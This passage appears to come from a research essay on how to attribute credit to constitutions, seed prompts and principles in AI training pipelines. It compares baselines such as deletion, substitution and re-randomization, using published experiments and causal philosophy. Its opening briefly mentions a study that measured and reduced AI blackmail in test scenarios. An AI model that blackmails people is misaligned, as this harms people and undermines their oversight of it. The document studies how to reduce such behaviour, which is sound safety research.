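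The 7 and 12 points also depend on the order in which the researchers added the two inputs. The reasoning is part of the demonstrations, so no pipeline in this comparison can include it without them, and a Shapley value cannot be calculated. Documents can supply reasoning separately, but the last row is not comparable with the others because it measures only blackmail and has a baseline of 65% instead of 22%. Its 46-point reduction therefore does not show that documents are more than six times as effective as demonstrations.

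Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the format of the documents mattered by turning each one into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the conversations. Some of the credit for constitutional documents therefore belongs to their format, at least when v is knowledge of the constitution.

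In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, so the situation changed as well as the answers. This set had 3 million tokens, compared with about 30 million for the demonstrations in the second row. Omitting the step that improved the wording of the users' prompts raised the rate only from about 1% to 2%.

How much the prompts matter may depend on how carefully Claude wrote the answers. When Claude wrote them under an instruction about values but did not do the final rewrite, the rate of harmful actions was 3% with scenarios like the tests and 19% with advice conversations. The prompts may not account for all of this 16-point difference, because the set of test-like scenarios was also about ten times as large and used a different instruction. With the final rewrite, the rate with advice conversations was about 1%, so no other set of prompts could do better by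 more than about a point.

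## Drawing the seed prompts again

To measure how much credit seed prompts deserve, a researcher has to change the seeds and keep the rest of the pipeline the same, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do.

### How seeds shape the generated data

Every SELF-INSTRUCT prompt for new instructions contains human-written seeds, so the seeds keep influencing new instructions even after the model has written tens of thousands. Wang and colleagues also included 31 seeds when they prompted GPT-3 to classify each new instruction as a classification task or not, and a fixed selection when they prompted it to write example inputs and answers. Seeds can therefore affect the form of the answers as well as the subjects of the instructions.

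Many of the generated instructions that passed Wang and colleagues' filter shared little wording with even the most similar seed. The data set as a whole can still resemble the seed set. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a new problem from each seed reasoning problem, and measured how difficult both were for the small model they were training. The difficulty of a single seed barely predicted the difficulty of the problem written from it, but harder seed sets produced harder data sets. Removing one seed may therefore have no visible effect even if the set as a whole matters a great deal.

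It is also hard to predict which seeds will work well. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Prompting*, had a model write new worked examples from a few seeds and then solve problems using those new examples as a guide, without any training. They repeated this with two more random seed sets. The seeds that helped the model most when used directly did not necessarily lead to the most useful new examples.

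### Generating prompts without seeds

Deleting the seed prompts is possible only if the generator can write prompts without seeing examples. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this with chat models. A chat model learns from conversations in which a marker opens each user's turn. When it receives only this marker, it writes a plausible user request, which it can then answer.

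The team compared this method with SELF-INSTRUCT. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate 100,000 conversations with each method and trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on each set. A GPT judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of a reference model.

| Test | Preferred with seeds (%) | Preferred without seeds (%) | Credit of the seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length | 7.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |
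| Arena-Hard | 4.0 | 15.7 | −11.7 |

The seeds get negative credit on both tests. Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that most SELF-INSTRUCT instructions followed the seeds' patterns and so lacked variety. But the two methods also differ in their prompts and in how they produce answers, so the seeds may not explain the whole difference.

The pipeline without seeds still depends on human-written prompts, because the generator learned from such prompts during its chat training. The researchers suspected it retains an implicit memory of them. Deleting the seeds therefore compares them with what the generator writes by default, much as deleting a principle compares it with the judge's default behavior.

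This default would matter a great deal in a safety study. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the Magpie data as potentially harmful, and most of that was specialized advice, such as medical or legal. If a developer deleted a seed set of harmful requests and used Magpie instead, a principle about refusing such requests would rarely apply. The seeds could then get large positive credit for refusals, even though the same baseline gives seeds negative credit for general helpfulness.

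*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two kinds of seeds, using the same teacher model, student model and amount of data for each. Both kinds were harmful requests, so neither is a neutral substitute for the other.

To re-randomize the seeds, Wang and colleagues could have asked the same labmates for another 175 tasks. Researchers can also draw new seeds from an existing collection.

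### Five sets of three demonstrations

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. The team showed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 three example tasks and had it write a fourth. They took the examples, which they called demonstrations, from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. Each demonstration had an instruction, an input and a constraints line, which listed the permitted answers (such as "True" or "False") or read "None". The team used five sets of three demonstrations, so the model generated 68,478 examples from only 15.

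To see how much the choice of demonstrations mattered, the team trained T5-LM, an 11-billion-parameter model, separately on 2,000 examples generated from each set. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds (which are unrelated to seed prompts). They also trained on a mix of 400 examples from each set. The scores measure how much the models' answers overlap with reference answers on other examples from Super-Natural Instructions.

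The last two columns of the table apply re-randomization to these scores. The first subtracts the average of the other four sets, and the second leaves set 4 out of that average.

| Set | Score | Demonstrations with constraints | Credit against the other sets | Credit with set 4 left out of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9 ± 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
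| 3 | 46.8 ± 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 1 of 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 5 | 46.0 ± 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mix | 46.1 ± 0.3 | | | |

Honovich and colleagues concluded that the pipeline was largely robust to the choice of demonstrations, with set 4 as the one outlier. The other four sets scored within a point of each other, so each gets little credit when another of the four replaces it.

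Every version had three demonstrations, so their low credit does not mean that the pipeline could do without them. T5-LM scored only 24.3 on the collection's test tasks before any of this training, so the procedure as a whole had a large effect. But that figure doesn't separate the demonstrations' contribution from text-davinci-002's. The team could have tested removing the demonstrations fairly easily, since their prompt in this experiment ended with a request to write instructions and inputs for other tasks, which would still make sense without them.

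The mix also differs from re-randomization. Its score, 46.1, comes from one model trained on data from all five sets, while the re-randomization score, 45.5, is the average for separately trained models. The two scores could differ much more if a small amount of data from one set were enough to teach the model something that the other sets lack.

### Why the fourth set did worse

Honovich and colleagues looked for the cause of the low score and found that 1,376 of the 2,000 examples (69%) generated from set 4 had no constraints, compared with 28 to 880 for the other sets. Set 4 was also the only set in which two of the three demonstrations had no constraints, so the generator roughly reproduced the proportion in its demonstrations.

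Constraints matter because text-davinci-002 receives them as input when it generates the answer to each new task. The team removed them before training, so they could affect the trained model only through the generated tasks and answers. In a separate experiment, a pipeline scored 46.9 with constraints, 43.9 when the team withheld them from the generator during the answer step, and 41.7 when the team removed them from the whole process. The last score is almost the same as set 4's 41.9.

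This is good evidence that the missing constraints caused most of the drop, but set 4 also covered different tasks. A more direct test would be to edit set 4 without redrawing it. One demonstration in the set is an arithmetic problem whose instruction requires an answer to one decimal place, but whose constraints line reads "None". A researcher could copy the requirement into that line, generate another 2,000 examples and see how much of the lost score returns.

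Sets like this one may be fairly common. Ten of the 15 demonstrations have constraints. If two thirds of the tasks in the collection do, and a researcher draws three at random, the chance that at most one has constraints is

(1/3)³ + 3 × (2/3) × (1/3)² = 7/27, or about 26%.

We would expect one or two of five random sets to have this problem. A larger seed set is much less likely to be so unbalanced. The share of demonstrations with constraints has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points in a set of three, but under 4 in a set of 175. The three demonstrations also appear in every prompt, so their peculiarities do not average out as the data set grows. The same is true of a single sentence that guides a whole pipeline, such as Lowet and Kurzeja's behavioral seed.

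### Why one redraw is not enough

Suppose Honovich and colleagues had used only set 1 and measured its credit against one other set. They would have found 0.1 points if they had drawn set 3, but 5.0 if they had drawn set 4. Training more models on the same two sets would not have helped, because the difference comes mainly from which set they drew.

Two kinds of variation are involved. Let σ_d be the standard deviation between draws of the seed prompts, and σ_r the standard deviation between training runs on a single draw. A researcher trains a models with the actual seeds, draws k new seed sets and trains n models with each. If all the variation is independent, the estimated credit has a variance of

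σ_r²/a + σ_d²/k + σ_r²/(kn).

Only a larger k reduces the middle term. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests with the actual seeds and 64% with one new set, σ_d is 4 points, and σ_r is 2 points.

| New seed sets | Runs with the actual seeds | Runs with each new set | Total runs | Standard deviation of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.5 |

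With one redraw, the 6-point credit is only 1.2 times its standard deviation. Eighteen more training runs on the same two seed sets hardly improve the estimate. If the researcher instead uses them for nine more seed sets and more runs with the actual seeds, a credit of 6 points would be almost four times its standard deviation.

If we treat the ± figures as standard deviations, the scores in *Unnatural Instructions* give rough estimates of 2.1 points for σ_d and 0.5 for σ_r, so the choice of demonstrations mattered much more than chance in training. Without set 4, the estimates fall to 0.4 and 0.3. Five draws are too few to measure σ_d well when one of them changes the estimate this much.

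Honovich and colleagues generated only one batch of examples from each set, so the differences between sets are also partly due to chance in generation. But chance is unlikely to explain why set 4 produced unusually many examples without constraints.

A trained model's answers vary too. *SHARD* (2026) tested a method of making models safe and helpful. Retraining every model several times would have cost too much, so the researchers generated five answers to each of 50 prompts from the same trained model. The results hardly changed, but the researchers acknowledged that this was no substitute for repeated training. Such a test does not measure σ_d or σ_r in the formula above.

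The size of σ_r also depends on the behavior. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three training runs of one recipe differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe tested. But all three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. One run might therefore be enough to see a seed set's effect on the language a model reasons in, but measuring its effect on accuracy would take many runs.

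*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found similar differences in cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. When models were trained three times on the same instructions, some biases were consistent, while others were close to zero in one run and much stronger in another. The pattern of biases averaged over the runs correlated strongly with that of the fully trained model. Averaging reduces noise from training, but if all the runs share one seed set, the average still reflects that set's peculiarities.

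### How the pool changes the credit

The distribution D is the pool from which a researcher draws new seeds. In the invented medical pipeline, the original seeds led to safety warnings in 60% of answers. The next table uses that example again and lists two other possible pools alongside the patients' questions.

| Pool | Average with redrawn seeds (%) | Credit of the original seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
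| Rewordings of the original questions | 59 | 1 |
| Patients' questions | 55 | 5 |
| Requests of every kind | 25 | 35 |

As with principles, the original seeds look important against the wide pool but not against the narrow one. A wide pool also tends to increase σ_d, so the researcher needs more draws. Widening the pool can also lower the credit, if it adds seed sets that produce even more warnings and so raises the average.

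In *Unnatural Instructions*, removing one set, set 4, from the pool changes the sign of the credit for sets 2 and 5. Either pool can be right, depending on how D is defined. Set 4 belongs in the pool if D is any three tasks from the collection, but not if D is the sets that a careful developer would accept after checking for constraints.

Redrawing seed sets from a pool gives no credit to anything that all the sets share. Honovich and colleagues' five seed sets all used the format of Super-Natural Instructions, and so did the test. When the team added reworded versions of the generated instructions to their full data set, the score on Super-Natural Instructions fell from 51.9 to 49.3, but the score on LMentry, which tests basic language skills in other formats, rose from 42.0 to 50.7. They thought that models trained without the rewordings relied too much on the demonstrations' format. Redrawing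 demonstrations from the same collection could not have revealed this reliance.

A seed set can also get substantial credit when the baseline is random draws from the same pool. Kessler and colleagues compared random seeds with seeds chosen by several methods, including picking those the model in training was unsure how to answer. Across four sets of reasoning problems, random seeds needed 33% to 100% more training data to match the best method. The chosen and random seeds came from the same collection, so the advantage came from how the seeds were selected.

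### Redrawn seeds and safety

Most of these experiments measured task performance. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 redraw the seeds and measure safety or values, and none appears to combine a broad pool of human-written seeds with repeated training on each draw.

The closest study is *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025). A model writes harmful requests, along with a safe and a harmful answer to each, and is then trained to make the safe answers more likely and the harmful ones less likely. The team tried three seed sets of ten requests each with Alpaca-13B, which had little safety training. On a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, the trained models scored 96.6%, 96.6% and 98.3%, compared with 65.5% for the original Alpaca.

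With another seed set as the baseline, each set therefore gets a credit of at most 1.7 points in either direction. The improvement of 31 to 33 points over the original model comes from the whole procedure, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain without seeds.

The three sets also came from a narrow pool, since Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them all and each set had one request for each of the same ten areas, such as fraud and privacy violation. Alpaca then divided each area into topics and wrote requests about every topic. The list of areas stayed the same in every version, so it probably determined most of the subject matter whichever seeds the team used. Drawing a new list would test an input that may matter more than the seeds.

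The test could not have detected small effects either. The percentages fit a test of 58 questions, on which 98.3% is one more correct answer than 96.6%. The published scores for the second set are also doubtful. They match the first set's in all four categories, but the overall score is 1.8 points lower, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The team reported no repeated training runs for any of the seed sets.

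Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias instead, and compared two ways of using human text. They repeatedly trained a small model on its own generated biographies. In one version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one. In the other, the researchers gave the model three complete human-written biographies, drawn again for each new one. The table shows how unequally the trained models recognized the occupations of men and women, with higher scores meaning more bias. After training on human-written biographies alone, the score was 13.2.

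| Round of training | First 30 tokens | Three full biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Full biographies led to more bias in the first two rounds and less in the last two. By the fifth round, the model trained that way had also become worse at recognizing occupations, with 71.7% accuracy compared with 77.4% for the other model. Because the researchers drew new biographies for every prompt, each training set already mixed thousands of draws. The results can therefore inform how to use human examples, but they don't measure how much the bias would change if a developer replaced one fixed set of seeds with another.

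## Which baseline answers which question

Most experiments on constitutions and seed prompts use a baseline that suited another purpose. Researchers who explain individual predictions have directly debated which baseline to use, and many of their arguments also apply to training inputs.

### One explicit reference

Sundararajan and Najmi favor comparing an input with one reference that the user chooses explicitly. Readers can then see exactly what the explanation compares, and the credit doesn't depend on the rest of the data, as it does with conditional expectation. With that method, if every value in a patient's record is unique, no other training example matches it on any feature, so all the features get equal credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this.

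When a developer revises a constitution, the old version is the obvious baseline. People can read both documents, and the new one is credited with the difference the revision made.

Chen and colleagues objected that choosing a single baseline can be somewhat arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledged that choosing a baseline and understanding its effect takes work, but they thought the freedom to choose was useful because it lets people fit an explanation to the decision they face. They suggested averaging over random baselines when no candidate stands out. A developer writing its first constitution has no old version to use as a baseline, so it might do the same.

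### An average over many references

Chen and colleagues doubted that a neutral value always exists. Even the average of a data set may not be neutral. The average of a gender variable, for example, describes someone half male and half female, who appears nowhere in the data. They preferred to average the model's predictions over values from many real people. Re-randomization takes the same approach to constitutions, because ten documents can't be averaged into one.

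An average over baselines can include irrelevant comparisons. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they drew reference values evenly from the whole possible range, nearly every reference had some capital gains. The person whose prediction they were explaining had none, like over 90% of the people in the data, so almost all the credit went to capital gains.

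Positive and negative credits can also cancel out in an average. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got an average credit of 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, because it raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others. Yet the hour had the largest credit of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

Merrick and Taly proved that the Shapley value for a set of references is the mean of the Shapley values for each reference alone, so a researcher can look at the individual values before trusting the mean. They also grouped references that gave similar credit, which revealed patterns the overall mean had hidden. They did not conclude that researchers should stop averaging.

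### Choosing the reference by the question

Merrick and Taly mainly advised writing down a contrastive question first and using it to choose the references. Research in the social sciences supports this. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), people usually explain an event by answering "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it did not get an A−, so the right references are the essays that got an A− rather than all the essays in the class.

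When a model rejected a loan applicant, the choice of question changed which features appeared to contribute to the rejection. With all applications as the baseline, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the applicant's risk score, while credit score, income and debt relative to income added 0.00 each. With only accepted applications as the baseline, recent accounts added 0.11 and the other three added 0.02 to 0.03 each. Someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that those three features had nothing to do with the rejection.

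Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, narrowed the references further, to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected one. A customer with new accounts and no mortgage may learn little from a comparison with homeowners who have had accounts for years. On three public data sets, using the 100 nearest such cases gave better guidance on what to change than the usual backgrounds did. Albini and colleagues measured this guidance with a score they designed for that purpose, so the result does not extend to other uses.

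For an auditor, references this similar could be a mistake. Suppose a lender's model treats all new customers harshly. If the references are other new customers, the age of the account gets almost no credit, and the auditor misses the problem. Following the advice to start from a question can prevent this, because the auditor is asking why new customers do worse than longtime ones and so needs longtime customers as references.

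### Removing information and staying realistic

Even a clear question may not have a good baseline. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off for images between removing information and staying realistic, and it applies to constitutions too.

Leaving a blank where the judge's prompt normally has a principle removes all of the principle's content, but the judge may react oddly to the gap. Another company's constitution reads naturally, but it probably also includes principles about honesty and avoiding harm, so using it removes much less of the content. An unrelated document falls somewhere between the two, although Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook had effects of its own.

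Picard and colleagues responded by constructing a baseline for each model. Similarly, the developer of a constitution would search for a principle under which the judge has no preference between the answers of interest, and would have to repeat the search for every judge. The credit would also be relative to an indifferent judge, but deleting the principle would not make the judge indifferent.

Perhaps no baseline is best for everything. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value, and none did best on all their measures. Versions that concentrated credit on a few features were also more sensitive to small changes in the input.

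### Deletion and the decision to drop a principle

A developer considering whether to drop a principle should use a model retrained without it as the baseline, because dropping the principle would produce that model. Chen and colleagues criticized explanations that train a separate model for each set of features, since those models may have little to do with the original. That criticism is fair if the aim is to explain a finished model, but the developer is choosing between two pipelines.

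The result applies only to the deletion that the developer tested. In a sampled list of 16 equally effective principles, each one gets zero credit under deletion. But if the judge picks the safer answer 90% of the time under any of them and 60% of the time with none, a developer who deleted the whole list because of those zeros would lose 30 percentage points. Deleting the principles one at a time and retesting after each deletion would avoid the mistake, because the last remaining principle would get 30 points of credit.

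If the developer plans to replace the principle with other text, the right baseline is that replacement, not deletion.

### Neutral substitution and the effect of content

Neutral substitution is a suitable baseline for testing whether an effect comes from a document's content or from the procedure that uses it. Both pipelines include the procedure, so comparing them cancels out most of its effect.

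Comparing a principle with one substitute is rarely enough. In the invented medical pipeline, the harm-avoidance principle got a leave-one-out credit of 35 points against the formatting principle. If replacing it with a principle about correct spelling left warnings in 48% of answers, the credit would be only 12 points. If several unrelated substitutes gave similar results, the developer could be more confident that the credit belonged to the harm-avoidance principle's content.

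Sometimes a principle's content and procedure are impossible to separate. A principle might tell the judge to list the risks of each answer before choosing. Replacing it with an equally long principle about spelling would remove both the concern with risk and the extra reasoning, so the credit would not show which of them mattered.

### Re-randomization and the effect of particular authors

Re-randomization tests whether it mattered that these particular people wrote the constitution or the seed prompts by asking what other people would have written. But its average can be misleading. If the actual principle gives a v of 60, and half of the alternative drafts give 40 and half give 80, the alternatives average 60 and the credit is zero, even though any other draft would have changed v by 20 points. Researchers should therefore publish the spread along with the mean.

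The pool also limits the conclusion, because features that all the drafts share get no credit. If all the drafters work for one company, low credit means only that it made little difference who at the company wrote the text. To find out whether the public would have written something different, the researcher would need drafters from outside the company.

### Causes as contrasts

Some philosophers think ordinary causal claims also depend on a baseline. In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer argues that such claims have four parts when written out in full: c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. Here c and e are the actual cause and effect, and c\* and e\* are alternatives to them. Roughly, the claim is true if e\* would have happened had c\* happened.

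Schaffer's example is a railway switch with three settings. "Local" sends a train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, since they would have arrived either way.

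The experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues has the same structure. Training on the deontological constitution, rather than none, caused the model to refuse harmful requests it would otherwise have fulfilled. Using that constitution rather than the consequentialist one made little difference to refusals but a large difference to the moral views the model endorsed. A researcher who claims that "the constitution made the model safer" therefore has to specify both the alternative input and the alternative outcome.

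The more common view is that causation relates two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes this as "widely assumed but seldom defended". Its supporters can say that oxygen is always among the causes of a forest fire, but that mentioning it is usually pointless. Schaffer replies that forest rangers would deny that oxygen caused the fire, and that people do not normally deny something true just because it is irrelevant. A researcher assigning credit can state both alternatives, so it matters little who is right about the word "cause".

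The contrastive view also affects how to interpret averages. Northcott (2008) argued that contrastive causation is well defined only if all of the alternatives to the cause, or none of them, are related in the right way to the alternative outcomes. In the example of the divided drafts, half would have lowered v and half would have raised it, so by Northcott's standard there is no definite answer to whether the actual principle, rather than the others, raised the number of warnings. The zero average still describes the pool correctly, but no replacement available to the developer would have left v unchanged.

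### Defaults and normality

Another approach is to ask which alternatives are normal. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) starts from two stories. In one, lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. In the other, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. Either the absence of poison or the antidote would be enough for the victim to survive, just as either the lightning or the match would be enough to start the fire.

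The two stories have the same logical structure, but most people say that the lightning and the match both caused the fire, and that the antidote did not cause the victim to survive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) concludes from such pairs that causation must involve more than the equations that describe what depends on what.

Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean statistically common, or in line with a moral rule, a law, a policy or the way something is supposed to work. Showing that the antidote mattered requires imagining a situation with poison and no antidote. Their definition allows this comparison only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning people's coffee is not normal, so the antidote gets no credit.

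A harm-avoidance principle and a cautious judge fit the same pattern, since either is enough to make the judge prefer the safer answer. Deleting the principle has no effect, and it matters only if one imagines a careless judge. Whether the principle deserves credit then depends on whether a careless judge is a normal possibility or a far-fetched one. As models differ so much in their caution about medical questions, a developer who expects to change judges has good reason to take the possibility seriously. (A default in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense is an assumption about what is normal. A judge's default behavior is something that a researcher can measure.)

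### Whether credit becomes arbitrary

If credit depends on a baseline, and the baseline depends on someone's question or idea of what is normal, a company could seemingly credit whichever input it liked. In the medical pipeline, it could report that the constitution was responsible for 75% of the effect by choosing neutral substitution, or 17% by choosing deletion.

Halpern and Hitchcock faced the same worry about causation, which many people expect to be objective. They replied that the facts about what depends on what are objective once someone has chosen the variables. Judgments about which factor was "the" cause do depend on norms and purposes, but people can give reasons for and against those norms. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) gives the example of a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer has to justify the model behind the claim, and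 the other side has to know what counts as a fair objection to it.

The same division applies to credit. Anyone who repeated the experiments on the medical pipeline enough times would get the same figures, and each figure is a fact about one contrast. But presenting one of them as the constitution's credit requires a further reason, such as a decision the developer is about to make.

Blanchard and Schaffer objected that defaults "come close to a free parameter". In their example, some flowers die because nobody waters them, and people blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, although either could have saved the flowers. Blanchard and Schaffer would leave the Queen out of the model because her watering the flowers is not a serious possibility. Fischer replies in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that deciding which possibilities are serious requires the same ideas about what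 is normal, and that leaving the Queen out hides those ideas in the choice of variables. If people state their defaults, they can see whether they disagree about facts or norms.

A developer and a critic could likewise agree on every result for the medical pipeline and still disagree about whether the constitution deserves the credit. If both name their baselines, they can discuss which comparison matters instead of arguing about the measurements. They may never agree, and Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking allows for pairs of situations that nobody can rank. In such a case, both figures should be kept.

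The choice of variables can still influence the result. In Halpern and Hitchcock's forest fire example, a model with no variable for campfires can't show that a campfire was the cause. Similarly, a study that varies only the constitution and the seed prompts can't give any credit to the judge, however much the judge contributed.

### Credit and responsibility

Causal credit goes to inputs such as documents and prompts, while moral and legal responsibility falls on people and organizations and usually also depends on what they knew, intended and had a duty to do.

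Low credit for a principle or seed prompt does not excuse the people who wrote it. Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a victim drinks poisoned tea, but someone else shoots the victim dead before the poison works. The victim would have died without the shooting, but the shooting clearly caused the death. Similarly, suppose a company writes a principle that encourages dangerous medical advice, and its seed prompts would have led to the same advice without the principle. The principle gets zero credit under deletion, but the company is still responsible for choosing to write it.

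High credit does not show that anyone was at fault either. Seed prompts written by crowdworkers might account for most of a harmful behavior even though the workers followed reasonable instructions and could not have foreseen the result.

Omissions are even harder to assess because there is no principle to delete. If a constitution doesn't cover self-harm, a researcher can add a principle about it and measure what it would have changed. Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can be a cause. Either way, the experiment cannot show that the company had a duty to include the principle.

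Blame can also affect judgments about causes. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to say an action caused an outcome if they thought the action was wrong or knew it broke a policy. A researcher who has already decided whom to blame may find one baseline more natural than another. Choosing the baseline before seeing the results reduces this risk.

### What a report of credit should state

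Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a credit figure. The table lists them for deletion in the medical pipeline, assuming the developer kept the amount of training constant and ran each pipeline six times.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The baseline | Deletion of the harm-avoidance principle and of the medical seed prompts, separately and together |
| What filled the gap | The other principles and the judge's cautious default; requests about emails and history in place of medical questions |
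| What else changed | The subjects of the training examples, but not their number or the number of training steps |
| The number of runs | Six for each of the four pipelines, so each Shapley credit has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points |
| Whether the ranking survives a second baseline | No; the seeds lead by 37.5 points to 7.5 under deletion, and the principle leads by 30 to 10 under neutral substitution |

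After deleting a principle or seed prompt, a developer can easily overlook what replaced it, because nobody chose the replacement. The developer can find out by reading a sample of the new prompts and checking how the judge now chooses between answers.

If the baseline is an average, the report should also give the number of draws. When Merrick and Taly used 100 references in the bicycle model, the 95% interval for the hour's average credit ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so they could not tell whether the credit was positive or negative. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

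With two inputs, a second baseline requires three more pipelines, since both baselines share the pipeline that uses the actual inputs. The second baseline should replace the removed inputs in a different way from the first. Two pools of similar harm-avoidance principles would probably give the same ranking, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

If the ranking changes, the developer can report each contrast in full instead of a single percentage. With the medical seeds in place, the principle raised the share of answers with warnings from 50% to 60% compared with deleting it, and from 25% to 60% compared with using the formatting rule.
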